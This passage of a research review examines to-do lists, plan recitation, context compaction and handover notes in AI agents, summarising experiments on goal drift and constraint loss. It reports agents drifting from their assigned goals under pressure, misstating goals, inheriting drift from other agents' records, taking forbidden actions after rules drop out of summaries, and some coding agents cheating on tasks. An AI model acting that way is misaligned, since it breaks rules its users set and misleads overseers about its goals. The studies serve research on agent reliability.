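The change from the second configuration to the third is the one relevant to recitation, because it keeps the plan in view. It added 13 successes in 240 trials. Nine of those were on the easy task, where the robot had the least to remember, and two were on the hard task. Binding the actions to the plan added nine successes on the hard task.

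Mahmud and colleagues treat these figures as indicative only, since 20 trials is few. The benefit of binding also depended on the model. With binding, successes rose from 125 to 143 in 180 trials for the three open models, but fell from 51 to 50 in 60 trials for GPT-4o.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues found a much larger difference between writing a rule down and enforcing it. They gave agents written lessons that correctly stated rules drawn from earlier failures. On ScienceWorld, 70% of runs broke a rule both with and without the lessons, but none did when software blocked the forbidden actions.

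However, enforcing a plan makes the accuracy of the stored text more important. The robot's plan is a sequence of tool calls, written once at the start, and it may not include any of the user's conditions. Suppose the bookshop agent planned to read the price file, update the catalogue and check the website. A harness that allowed only those actions would entrench the plan, because the agent would have to make a new one before it could ask the owner about a large price rise, even if it remembered the rule.

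The hard task tests whether the robot remembers where a landmark was, which is a different kind of memory from the one that matters to the bookshop owner. The agent plans afresh for each user request, so when the user finally asks it to return to the landmark, that goal is new and only a few words long.

### Short goals and long requests

A household task such as putting a hot apple in the fridge has one object, one change and one destination. An agent that copies this goal 40 times can hardly get it wrong, especially with the previous copy just above. ALFWorld checks only whether the agent completed the task, and its tasks contain no instructions to ask first or leave something alone. The runs are also short. The open models in the StateAct experiments worked within at most 16,000 tokens, a small fraction of what a coding agent can produce in one run.

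A long request has more conditions that an agent could drop or reword. The household tasks also put almost no restrictions on how the agent works, and compaction dropped that kind of instruction most often. WebShop's tasks are somewhat closer to long requests. For example, one asks for a deodorant of a particular size and scent, for sensitive skin, at under $50. The effect of the goal line there ranged from a gain of 10 points to a loss of 8.

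The paired StateAct agents differ only in the goal line, so their results show that restating the goal has a causal effect, at least for those models and tasks. They don't show what happens when the restatement is wrong, because the goal line always matched the task. Changing one condition in the goal line would test that.

Kim and colleagues ran a similar experiment with thoughts instead of goals. They stopped a Llama-3.1-8B agent partway through a task that involved heating an apple and throwing it away, inserted different thoughts, and measured how likely each next action became. Incorrect or conflicting thoughts made inappropriate actions more likely, even though the task description was still in the context. The researchers concluded that the model relied mainly on the inserted thought and much less on the earlier history. This is what entrenchment would look like over a single step,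 but the experiment used only one small model, and the experimenters wrote the error.

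## Experiments that switch the to-do tool on and off

Coding agents get longer requests and work for many more turns than agents in household simulations. Researchers test what a planning tool does for them by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component, keeps the rest fixed and measures the difference. Fan and colleagues ran one on four models and 589 tasks. Szeider ran a smaller one with an ordinary to-do list.

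### A plan inserted at every turn

In the harness that Fan and colleagues built, a system instruction tells the model to break any task of about three or more steps into concrete steps before it does anything else. If the model has no plan on its first turn, a reminder repeats the instruction. The model writes the plan with a tool that works much like TodoWrite, and the harness inserts the current plan at every turn. To switch planning off, the researchers removed the instruction, the reminder, the tool and the inserted plan, and changed nothing else.

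They tested three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and one model from Mistral. SWE-Bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from Python software projects, and the agent has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 jobs to complete on the command line. The agents had up to 300 steps per task and a window of 128,000 tokens, and they attempted each task once with planning and once without. Each cell shows the result without planning and then with it:

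| Model | SWE-Bench success (%) | SWE-Bench cost per task | Terminal-Bench success (%) | Terminal-Bench cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6 → 25.2 | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0 → 13.5 | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6 → 44.0 | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1 → 28.1 | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8 → 65.8 | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1 → 44.9 | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5-128B | 69.0 → 68.6 | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3 → 37.1 | $3.71 → $2.22 |

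The weakest model solved 126 of the SWE-Bench problems with planning and 68 without it. Of the eight differences in success, only this one is statistically significant. For the other three models, planning lowered the success rate in five of six comparisons and left it unchanged in one.

Those drops are small. Nemotron-3 550B solved ten fewer of the 500 problems with planning, and the Mistral model solved two fewer. With one attempt per task, such differences could be chance. A rough check is possible because Fan and colleagues also ran every model with planning under four other ways of handling old context, which gives each model five SWE-Bench scores with planning at the same window size. For each of the three stronger models, the score without planning was higher than all five, though by at most 1.4 points. Planning may therefore slightly reduce accuracy for these models, and it almost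 certainly doesn't improve it much.

The to-do tool made the two strongest models about 30% cheaper to run on SWE-Bench, even though the plan added text to every turn. The cost per solved problem (cost divided by success rate) fell from $4.88 to $3.54 for Nemotron-3 550B and from $6.74 to $4.58 for the Mistral model, but rose from about $0.15 to $0.36 for the weakest model.

### Where the runs stopped

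To explain these results, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or checking the fix. Human annotators agreed with about 94% of the labels and diagnoses in a sample of 200 runs.

Without planning, Nemotron-3 30B's median SWE-Bench run lasted about five turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had edited any of the project's code. With planning, the median rose to 40 turns and the share without an edit fell to 27.8%. Most of the difference came from fewer runs ending while the model was still looking for the right place in the code.

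The model probably hadn't forgotten the problem report after five turns, when the report was only a few file reads back. A better explanation is that the model abandoned the task or treated it as finished, and that a list with unfinished items made this less likely. If so, the gain from 13.6% to 25.2% is evidence that a plan keeps a weak model working, but not much evidence about whether recitation prevents forgetting. The reminder to make a plan may also have helped, since it required a tool call at the point where some runs would have ended.

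This model also depended heavily on the harness in other ways. When Fan and colleagues kept the plan but removed the tools for reading, searching and editing files, leaving only a command line, the model's success rate fell to 10.2% and three quarters of its runs ended without an edit.

The stronger models had the opposite problem, spending too many turns on checks after they had made an edit. Nearly all of their SWE-Bench runs reached an edit with or without a plan. Planning shortened the median run from 108 turns to 74 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 68 to 53 for the Mistral model, mostly by reducing these later checks. On Terminal-Bench, planning lengthened runs that would have ended too early and shortened the longest ones, so its effect on cost depended on which kind a model produced more often.

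Fan and colleagues call the lost checks redundant. The success rates mostly support this, but the failed runs leave some doubt. GPT-5.5 also judged where each failed run first went wrong. With planning on, the number of failures in which the agent found the right lines but wrote a faulty fix rose from 92 to 111 for Nemotron-3 550B and from 86 to 94 for the Mistral model. More checking might have caught some of those mistakes, although one attempt per task is too few to establish that.

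An agent that stops checking once every item is complete is using the list to decide whether the job is finished. This saves money when the list is right, but it gives the agent fewer chances to notice a condition missing from the list.

The middle-sized Nemotron model fits neither pattern. Planning raised the share of its SWE-Bench runs that ended without an edit from 15.6% to 24.4%, or 44 more runs, but the model solved only 13 fewer problems. So planning doesn't always keep a model working, and a model's size alone doesn't predict how planning will affect it.

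### To-do lists for constraint problems

Szeider's agent writes programs for a constraint solver. The user describes a puzzle or a scheduling problem, the agent translates each condition into code, and the solver looks for an answer that meets all of them. These problems suit the question better than bug reports do, because the request consists largely of conditions and an agent that leaves one out will often get the wrong answer.

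Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved all 101 problems in the collection without a to-do list, so a list could not have raised its score. Szeider therefore tested the list on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, using 20 problems that Sonnet had solved quickly and 20 that had taken it longer. Haiku attempted each problem three times with the to-do tool and three times without.

On the easy problems, successes rose from 59 to 60 out of 60, while average token use rose by 191%, from 15,000 to 44,000, and the average time from 18 seconds to 38. On the hard problems, successes fell from 52 to 45 out of 60, and average token use rose by about 40%. The result changed on eight of the hard problems:

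| Hard problem | Successes without list (of 3) | Successes with list (of 3) | Tokens without list | Tokens with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number crossword | 0 | 2 | 1,986K | 1,592K |
| Sports schedule | 0 | 1 | 112K | 712K |
| Progressive party | 1 | 2 | 201K | 730K |
| Basketball schedule | 3 | 0 | 752K | 181K |
| Crew assignment | 3 | 0 | 80K | 137K |
| Wolf, goat and cabbage | 3 | 0 | 62K | 286K |
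| Letter arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 43K | 297K |
| Mario route | 3 | 2 | 243K | 291K |

The basketball problem is to build a season schedule that meets nine kinds of conditions, including home and away patterns, rival pairings and requirements for particular dates. Haiku solved it every time without the to-do list, using 752,000 tokens per run, but failed every time with the list, using about a quarter as many tokens.

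This could be entrenchment. The agent may have written a list that simplified or omitted a condition, completed every item, and saved an answer that satisfied its list but not the request. Or it may have listed every condition correctly but marked the work as completed without testing the program properly. Either would lead to short runs and wrong answers. Szeider counts successes and tokens but doesn't report which conditions the wrong schedules broke or what the lists contained, so we can't determine from the drop in tokens which explanation is right.

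The three successes out of three may also have been partly luck, because Haiku solved the same basketball problem in only one of three runs in Szeider's comparison of six models.

Stopping early can't explain the other large drops. On the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, the agent used more than four times as many tokens with the list and still failed every time. Szeider suggests that keeping the list distracted the agent in some cases. The length of a run also doesn't predict whether the list helps or hurts. Without the list, the number crossword used the most tokens and the basketball schedule used the second most.

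The fall from 52 to 45 is weak evidence about the tool's average effect, since a paired t-test across the 20 hard problems gives a p-value of about 0.25. The three falls from three successes to none are harder to attribute to chance. If the list made no difference and all six runs on a problem were independent, the chance of that exact pattern would be at most 1 in 64 for each problem, so one would expect fewer than one such case among 20. However, the runs may not have been independent. Szeider set the randomness of the models' word choice to zero for the six-model comparison. If the same setting applied here, the three runs in each condition would have been much alike, and almost any change to the prompt could have altered all three results together.

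Szeider now leaves the tool off by default, and some makers of deployed agents also report that to-do lists became a hindrance. The overhead comes partly from this agent's design, which keeps old lists in the history and has the model write each new one. Most of the easy problems also took only a few steps, so there was little for a list to organize. Fan and colleagues' harness didn't store the copies it inserted, and for the strongest models, the savings from ending runs earlier far exceeded the overhead of the plan.

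### The request stayed in the context

In both experiments, the agent could always see the original instruction. Fan and colleagues protected it from compaction, and Szeider's agent had no compaction. Neither experiment tested the case where a restatement should matter most, when the user's own words are no longer in the agent's context.

Compaction was also rarely necessary in Fan and colleagues' planning experiment. When the agents had no way to reduce old context, only 8.7% of SWE-Bench runs and 12.1% of Terminal-Bench runs exceeded the 128,000-token window. With a 32,000-token window, those figures rose to 78.7% and 61.0%. The researchers compared compaction methods at both sizes but switched planning off only at the larger one. A plan might be more useful in a small window, where more of the agent's earlier work is removed from context.

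Both experiments also lacked a plain reminder for comparison, so it's impossible to tell how much the agent's restatement contributed. The harness could have inserted the original problem report at every turn in place of the agent's plan. If that had kept Nemotron-3 30B working just as long, the benefit would have come from the reminder and not from the agent's own list. Szeider could have repeated the puzzle's conditions in the same way.

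Planning may also have caused some runs to fail while helping others succeed, which the overall success rates would not show. Fan and colleagues used a test that compares outcomes task by task, but they report only the totals and whether each difference was significant.

SWE-Bench's tests check whether the software works, so they also miss most of the instructions that agents tend to lose. An agent that fixed the bug but also changed a file the user wanted left alone could still pass. Under similar scoring, the bookshop agent would succeed if all the prices were correct, even if it hadn't asked the owner first. Szeider's problems do test conditions, but only conditions on the answer, not requirements to ask permission or leave something alone. Measures of goal drift come closer to what the bookshop owner would want to know.

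Fan and colleagues collected some evidence on how often agents look back at original text. In some of their setups, the harness replaced old tool outputs with short placeholders, and the model could call a tool to recover the exact wording. Models used this tool about once every two tasks on average with a 32,000-token window, and less than once in a hundred tasks with 128,000 tokens. Recovering the outputs didn't improve accuracy. An agent could often get the same information by re-reading a file, so the low usage doesn't prove that it would neglect a user's request. Still, giving an agent such a tool may not be enough to get it to check its summary against the original.

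### Newer models and larger systems

The two main experiments used models weaker than the best available in late 2026. *OpenGCUA* (2026) tested a to-do tool with more recent models in an agent that operates a computer. The tool raised the task score of Qwen3.8-Max from 62.4 to 64.0 and that of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 56.7 to 58.5. These gains are about as large as the losses that Fan and colleagues found for their stronger models, so for capable models the tool seems to have a small effect on success, and whether it helps or hurts may depend on the task.

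In *AdMem*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested planning as part of a larger change. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 play 20 text adventures with tools for planning the game and for opening and closing sub-goals. The harness also summarized each finished sub-goal. The agent completed eight games, the same number as plain ReAct, but its average progress score rose from 0.400 to 0.455. Any benefit could have come from the plan or from the summaries, which shortened the context.

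*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which adds explicit management of the task's state to Claude Code, reports a much larger gain. With Qwen 3.7-Plus as the model, success on a set of computer tasks rose from 51.8% to 80.7%. But the harness also gives each piece of work a fresh, limited context and has the results checked independently, and these changes might greatly improve an agent's performance even if its list stayed the same. It is also hard to isolate the list's effect in *CORPGEN* (2026), where an agent had to complete 46 office tasks in sessions that combined many tasks. The researchers added components one after another, including planning and task-tracking tools, and the largest gain came from a later addition that let the agent learn from previous runs.

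*Don't Stop Early* (2026) reports a result that fits the pattern Fan and colleagues found in their weakest model. It describes a research agent that writes reports for businesses and has explicit criteria for when a piece of research is complete. Without the component that controls when agents finish, the agent made 224 public searches instead of 327, and its score fell from 82.09 to 73.67. A list of unfinished work might also help by making it harder for an agent to stop too soon.

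*AblateCell* (2026) reports a larger drop for an agent that reproduces and tests published models of cells. Success fell from 88.9% to 65.4% and the cost rose by 55% when one agent did the work of a separate planner and executor. But this ablation removed a division of labour, and a single agent that maintains its own to-do list is closer to the version that did worse.

*YouRA* (2026) tests a persistent record, more like progress notes than a to-do list, that a research agent reads and updates. The researchers removed the record and three other components one at a time, using three Claude models on ten tasks. With 30 matched results for each removal, they could not tell whether removing the record did more harm than removing any of the other components.

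Before running such an ablation, researchers also need to know whether the agent uses the component. *MedicalHarness* (2026) makes this point about agent products, after counting how often their advertised features were used. Switching off a feature that almost never runs will show no effect, even if the feature is useful when it does run. Fan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by telling the model to make a plan before doing anything else. When an agent can decide whether to keep a list, finding no difference means little unless researchers also count the lists it wrote.

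### When planning interferes with other components

A planning tool may also behave differently depending on what else is in the harness. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested this by building an agent from every combination of five components: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. That gives 32 agents, which form 16 pairs that differ only in whether they include planning. The Shapley value of planning is a weighted average of the differences within those pairs.

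For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, this average was negative on both sets of questions. On HotpotQA, which requires facts from more than one Wikipedia article, planning lowered the score by 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1. On school mathematics problems, it lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. An agent with the other four components answered 42% of those problems correctly, and adding planning reduced that to 24%.

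The harm seems to shrink in larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, adding planning to an agent that already had tools lowered the score in six of eight combinations. The average drop across all eight was about 0.02. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent with tools alone scored 0.396 and the one with all five components scored 0.398. Most of these results come from a single run of 100 questions.

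Liu's planning component was a paragraph in the system prompt that told the model to plan before each action. The agents had no stored list and took at most four steps, with 256 tokens for each. That left little room for both a plan and the work itself, which may explain much of the harm. An agent that works for 100 turns has more to gain from a plan and more room to write one. The warning about combinations still applies, because an ablation in one harness measures what planning adds to that harness, and the same list might do more or less in another.

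### Planning once or at every step

Recitation is based on the assumption that an agent benefits from returning to its plan often. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared two schedules for planning. One agent chose each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one. The other wrote all its tool calls at the start, let the software carry them out, and made a new plan only if a call failed. Both used the same tools, instructions and worked examples.

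The researchers tested four models on five sets of questions about databases and Wikipedia. One question was which film under 60 minutes long features the actor Taylor Lautner. Planning at every step gave higher accuracy in 9 of the 20 comparisons and lower accuracy in 11. Most differences were under four points. Gemini-3-Flash was the main exception, scoring 15 to 17 points lower on two question sets when it planned at every step. Qwen3-235B gained almost 10 points from planning at every step on groups of Wikipedia questions.

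Planning once typically used a third to a half as many tokens as planning step by step, because the model didn't have to reread the tool descriptions and history before every call. Otani and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for step-by-step planning when they made the tools less forgiving, for example by having a search return one document instead of ten. They tested this because step-by-step planning is usually said to cope better with unreliable tools.

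Gemini did poorly partly because it got stuck repeating the same tool call. On one set of database questions, it did this in 29.3% of cases when planning at every step, compared with 1.9% when planning ahead. With the limited Wikipedia search, the figures were 66.9% and 13.9%. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing a complete new plan after a failure makes the model reconsider its whole approach, while choosing only the next action makes it easy to try the same thing again. This explanation fits the evidence from ReflAct that an agent gains more from relating its progress to the goal than from just being shown the goal.

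These agents planned individual tool calls for short, well-defined questions, and they received the user's question every time they planned. A to-do list describes larger pieces of work, which a coding agent often can't identify until it has explored the project. Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. But their result suggests that an agent could sometimes keep its plan unchanged until something goes wrong. It would then reword the user's conditions less often, and each new plan could start from the user's request instead of the previous list.

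## Experiments on goal drift and on inherited records

Success rates can miss broken instructions, so researchers who study goal drift give an agent a goal, pressure it to pursue a different one, and measure how far its actions move from the original goal.

### A fund manager under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the first thorough measurement of this kind over long runs. The agent manages a simulated investment fund with a goal set by the system prompt, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step represents one quarter, in which the agent can look up emissions and buy or sell stocks. High-emission stocks grow quickly and low-emission stocks barely grow, so the agent has to choose between profit and low emissions.

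In one setting, the agent spends 30 quarters reading news articles and emails that favour the other goal. For example, a pension fund complains about its returns, but nobody tells the agent to change its goal. If the agent starts to drift, later articles praise the new strategy. In the other setting, goal switching, the system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit until the fund reaches $5 billion and then to minimize emissions. The first phase lasts between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers score the ten quarters that follow, with or without the articles and emails.

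The main score compares the tested agent with a baseline agent that has the same goal but faces no pressure. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit the goal and the tested agent puts in 60%, the drift score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score for goal switching measures how much of the old, high-emission portfolio the agent failed to sell.

The researchers ran four models from 2024, with 20 runs per setting. When the system prompt only stated that the goal was profit, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and the two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted most. When the goal was low emissions, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. The researchers then added two sentences to the prompt, calling the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and telling it to spend its whole budget on that goal and ignore the alternative. This reduced drift significantly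 for every model and both goals. The added sentences repeat the goal but also rule out a compromise, so the improvement may have come from clarity rather than repetition.

Even with those sentences, most models drifted when they had to switch goals and abandon what they had done for many quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of 16 quarters, without outside pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never scored above zero for drift in 240 runs, some longer than 100,000 tokens, though it was slightly slow to sell old stocks in the hardest runs.

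At the end of the goal-switching runs, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal. Agents that drifted more also tended to misstate their goal, and under pressure GPT-4o mini did so in a large majority of runs. After long first phases without pressure, however, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o but misstated its goal more often. Without pressure, the misstatements were nearly all compromises, such as balancing emissions against returns. An agent that wrote such a compromise into its notes would pass it on to its next session. Because the researchers asked only at the end, we can't tell whether the wording of the goal changed before or after the behaviour.

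### Distance or imitation

Recitation should help if agents drift because the instruction is too far back in the context. Arike and colleagues tested whether this distance causes drift by replacing the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most agents then drifted much less than after a real first phase, and longer filler made little difference.

This weakens the position-based argument for recitation, though the test covered only the easier cases. The longest filler was about 39,000 tokens, less than a third of the smallest context window among the four models. Veseli and colleagues saw text at the beginning of the context lose its advantage at the halfway point. The filler was also a row of identical tokens, which is easier to ignore than 32 quarters of trading.

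The researchers then tested whether agents imitate their own earlier replies. They kept the user's messages from the first phase but replaced everything the agent had written or done with random strings. The more of these replies an agent had in its context, the more it drifted afterwards. However, an agent that copies random strings can't call its tools, which counts as maximum drift. The test therefore measures a tendency to imitate, not whether an agent adopts a different goal. Models that drifted more in this test also tended to drift more in the original runs, but most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

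The researchers also had two models swap records. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first phase than from its own. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, continuing from GPT-4o mini's first phase, bought unsuitable stocks for the first time. Most of these differences were not significant either. Each model's 20 runs also continued from the same recorded first phase, so an unusual record could have affected all of them.

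### Taking over from an agent that had drifted

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) made such takeovers its main experiment. It used the same trading simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two both with and without written reasoning. Its drift score depends on the current portfolio, so an agent that corrects itself can return to zero. If S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, M the money in stocks that don't, and T the total budget, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M)/T. Drift is 0 when the whole budget is in stocks that fit the goal and 1 when it is all in stocks that don't.

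None of these models drifted beyond minor fluctuations under 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for low emissions. The researchers then gave each newer model a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had it continue for ten more quarters. They did this ten times per model. The system prompt still set profit as the only goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and generally made it worse. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognized the right goal but struggled to return to it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

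In this simulation, an agent that drifts starts to receive messages praising its new direction. The newer models never saw this praise in their own runs, because they didn't drift, but they presumably inherited it along with GPT-4o mini's decisions. In one takeover, Qwen3-235B cited the fund's growing reputation and "positive recognition" while defending a renewable energy stock. Some of the inherited drift may therefore be a response to the praise. Giving the models a record with the same trades but without the praise would separate the effect of the praise from that of the decisions.

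Menon and colleagues also tested takeovers after the goal had switched, this time from low emissions to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the first phase and ten more quarters before another model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 quarters, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. When it lasted 32, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models typically invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

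Qwen3-235B did this even in a run of its own. It wrote that profit was now the sole objective and identified two stocks as candidates for sale, then kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. The agent had restated its goal correctly just before failing to act on it, so restating the goal alone did not prevent this error.

Neither team restated the goal partway through a run, so the experiments didn't test whether a reminder at the takeover would have helped. In the nearest test, Menon and colleagues removed a sentence from the system prompt that told the agent to count its existing investments as part of the budget. GPT-5-mini had followed the goal consistently with that sentence, but no longer did so fully without it. The sentence made little difference for the other models.

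Resisting a user message that openly contradicts the system prompt seems to be a different ability from resisting a misleading record with a long series of bad examples. To test the first ability, the researchers put a user message with the opposite goal straight after the system prompt. Both GPT models followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it next most often, although it was among the models most easily misled by a record. The Gemini models usually followed the user.

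Whether agents inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patient deaths pushed them to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than managing a portfolio. Other explanations are possible, since each model had only five runs and the goal was ethically loaded.

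### From another agent's history to an agent's own notes

An agent that resumes from its own notes also inherits a record. The takeovers show that a record can outweigh an instruction that is still in the context, as the entrenchment hypothesis predicts. But a trading history contains dozens of decisions, with reasons and results, while a to-do list may have ten lines. If imitation causes the drift, a short list gives the agent much less to imitate. On the other hand, a list spells out the next step, which an agent would have to infer from a history.

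Menon and colleagues ran one test with an agent's own record. After the agent had pursued profit for 15 quarters, they edited the system prompt to ask for low emissions, without announcing the change. The instruction at the top of the agent's context now contradicted 15 quarters of its own work. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to low emissions at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually did too. In one run, it noticed that it had been doing "the complete opposite" of its mandate and decided to sell everything.

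This is close to what entrenchment would look like over many steps, and reasoning seems to protect at least one model from it. But the record correctly described an earlier goal, and an agent could reasonably have assumed there was a reason for it. The researchers also didn't repeat the test with another model's record, so they can't say whether it mattered that the agent had written the record itself.

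*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* describes a different kind of task, 56 small games whose rules the player has to discover. Eight agents that each played once, with the complete record of all earlier games, did as well as one agent that played eight times and kept its full history. Performance fell when each agent received only a 300-character note from the one before. After eight games, a chain of these agents had reached the level that the single agent reached after about four.

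Most of that loss came from writing each note from the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record of every game, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. For one model, the share of a game's rules stated in the notes rose from 24% to 47%. Asking the writer to keep a structured ledger of what it had confirmed or ruled out made little difference. These notes record discoveries rather than a user's instructions, but the result supports the copy-chain model's main point that an agent should rewrite its notes from the original.

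### Which conditions survive compaction

In the inbox experiment from *Lost in Context Compaction*, 25 of 100 summaries kept the rule against deleting emails without approval. The agent broke the rule in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept it and in 28 of the other 75.

The same researchers then wrote 15 constraints, such as requirements to ask before acting, and inserted each into 150 long contexts, 50 each from chats, tool use and web research. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the constraints. GPT-5.4-mini kept the most, but its rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the source. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that people had written in real software bug reports.

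Salle and colleagues found far less loss in real coding sessions, where summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints according to one judge model and about 75% according to another. Their sessions came from Claude Code, while the other experiments used mostly smaller open models. They also counted descriptions of the product, which summaries rarely lose. The loss rate for current agents therefore depends heavily on the model and harness, and 17% is probably too pessimistic for the best agents.

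The bug reports provide some of the clearest evidence for recitation. One tested method, which kept only the last five turns of the conversation, preserved at most 0.4% of the inserted constraints in the main test but 17.5% of those in the bug reports. The user had spoken only once, at the start, so the agent must have restated the surviving constraints while it worked. An agent that repeats a constraint can therefore preserve it through a compaction that removes the user's own words. However, the judge checked whether the constraint was present in meaning, so a slightly weaker version might have passed.

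Summaries also kept a constraint more often when the researchers repeated it at several points in the user's messages, but the benefit levelled off at about 30 repetitions. A constraint near the end of the context usually survived better than one at the start, which is another reason to restate conditions shortly before compaction. However, late placement did not help in the tool-use sessions, which most resemble an agent's work.

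An agent can leave a rule out of its notes and also break it without the omission causing the violation. In the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues studied, the agents that cheated began doing so before the first compaction. An agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to restate it, so the cheating could explain the omission.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested cause and effect more directly. Agents received a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then worked on harmless tasks before receiving a request that broke the rule. With the full context, seven models never complied with the request in 189 sessions, but after the context was compacted into a summary once, they complied in 30% of sessions. In 81 sessions that Chen examined more closely, the agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but broke 40% of those it had dropped.

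Chen then edited the summaries given to one model, GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of sessions when the rule was missing from the summary and in none when Chen put it back, so the omission caused the violations. The 30% figure comes from a deliberately tight limit on summary length and would probably be lower in many products. When Chen varied that limit, the violation rate fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones.

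Compaction raised violations of company rules, such as spending limits, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing secret keys, by only 6 points, and models tend to follow those norms without instructions. The bookshop owner's 10% threshold is like a company rule, since no model would guess it.

Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 sessions for each pair. The cells show how often the agent broke the rule:

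| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek-V4 acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM-5.1 looked reliable when it used its own summaries but not when it used those of the other two models. Chen concludes that the outcome depends on the model that writes the summary, not the one that reads it. This is slightly overstated, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the reader. But no reader could fully make up for a poor summary. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also did worse with its own summaries than with GLM's, so an agent's own notes aren't necessarily the best ones for it to use.

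### Conditions that lose their force

An agent can include a condition in its notes and still weaken it, as the bookshop agent did when it changed "ask" to "flag". *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this in handovers between agents. In one example, a user wants to send a summary to a supplier before a deadline, but the security review is missing. The first agent correctly identifies the missing review as a reason to stop. The second writes a handover note that calls the review a formality, and the third, which sees the note but not the full policy, asks to send the summary.

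The researchers ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations. When the handover passed on the first agent's finding unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. When the condition had to fit into an existing plan, 65.3% of the notes weakened or omitted it, and the last agent took a forbidden action in 29.2% of cases. In a plan, a condition can evidently become just one more consideration. After repeated summarizing, 97.2% of notes were defective, but the rate of forbidden actions rose only to 31.9%, because an agent can act correctly despite a defective note.

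To measure the effect of the wording, Sun and colleagues took 64 notes, restored the missing information, and gave both versions to the same agents. Each row covers 128 runs:

| What the acting agent received | Recognized the condition as a reason to stop | Took a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Original note | 6.2% | 85.2% |
| Note with the full condition restored | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Note with everything restored except the explicit stop | 40.6% | 7.0% |
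| Original note, plus a prompt to check for authorization | 77.3% | 1.6% |

This is the closest any of these experiments comes to comparing a condition with its restatement, and the difference is very large. Part of the difference follows from the design, because the researchers told the acting agent to treat the note as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it. The repair also updated the note's status fields and, where necessary, its recommended action, so the agent received more than the missing words. The researchers chose situations that would put pressure on the note's writer, so the 85.2% doesn't estimate how often ordinary notes go wrong. The last row shows that an agent can avoid the forbidden action by checking whether it has permission, even while its note remains wrong.

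Memory systems can weaken conditions in a similar way. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 48 of 49 combinations of system and model, merging stored memories kept claims but dropped the limits on their use. It also suggests that rewriting, more than shortening, causes models to lose constraints. Part of its evidence is that replacing old tool outputs with placeholders worked as well as summarizing on a set of coding tasks. But success on those tasks doesn't show whether the agent kept its constraints, and Salle and colleagues point out that both methods left the original task prompt in the context.

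*Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that take over interrupted work. It found free-form notes competitive with other kinds of handover in several conditions, but warns that notes can do harm when they omit crucial evidence or when the next agent relies too heavily on the previous one's interpretation. That is a reason to check notes against the original request even when they look complete.

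### Text in the agent's own turn

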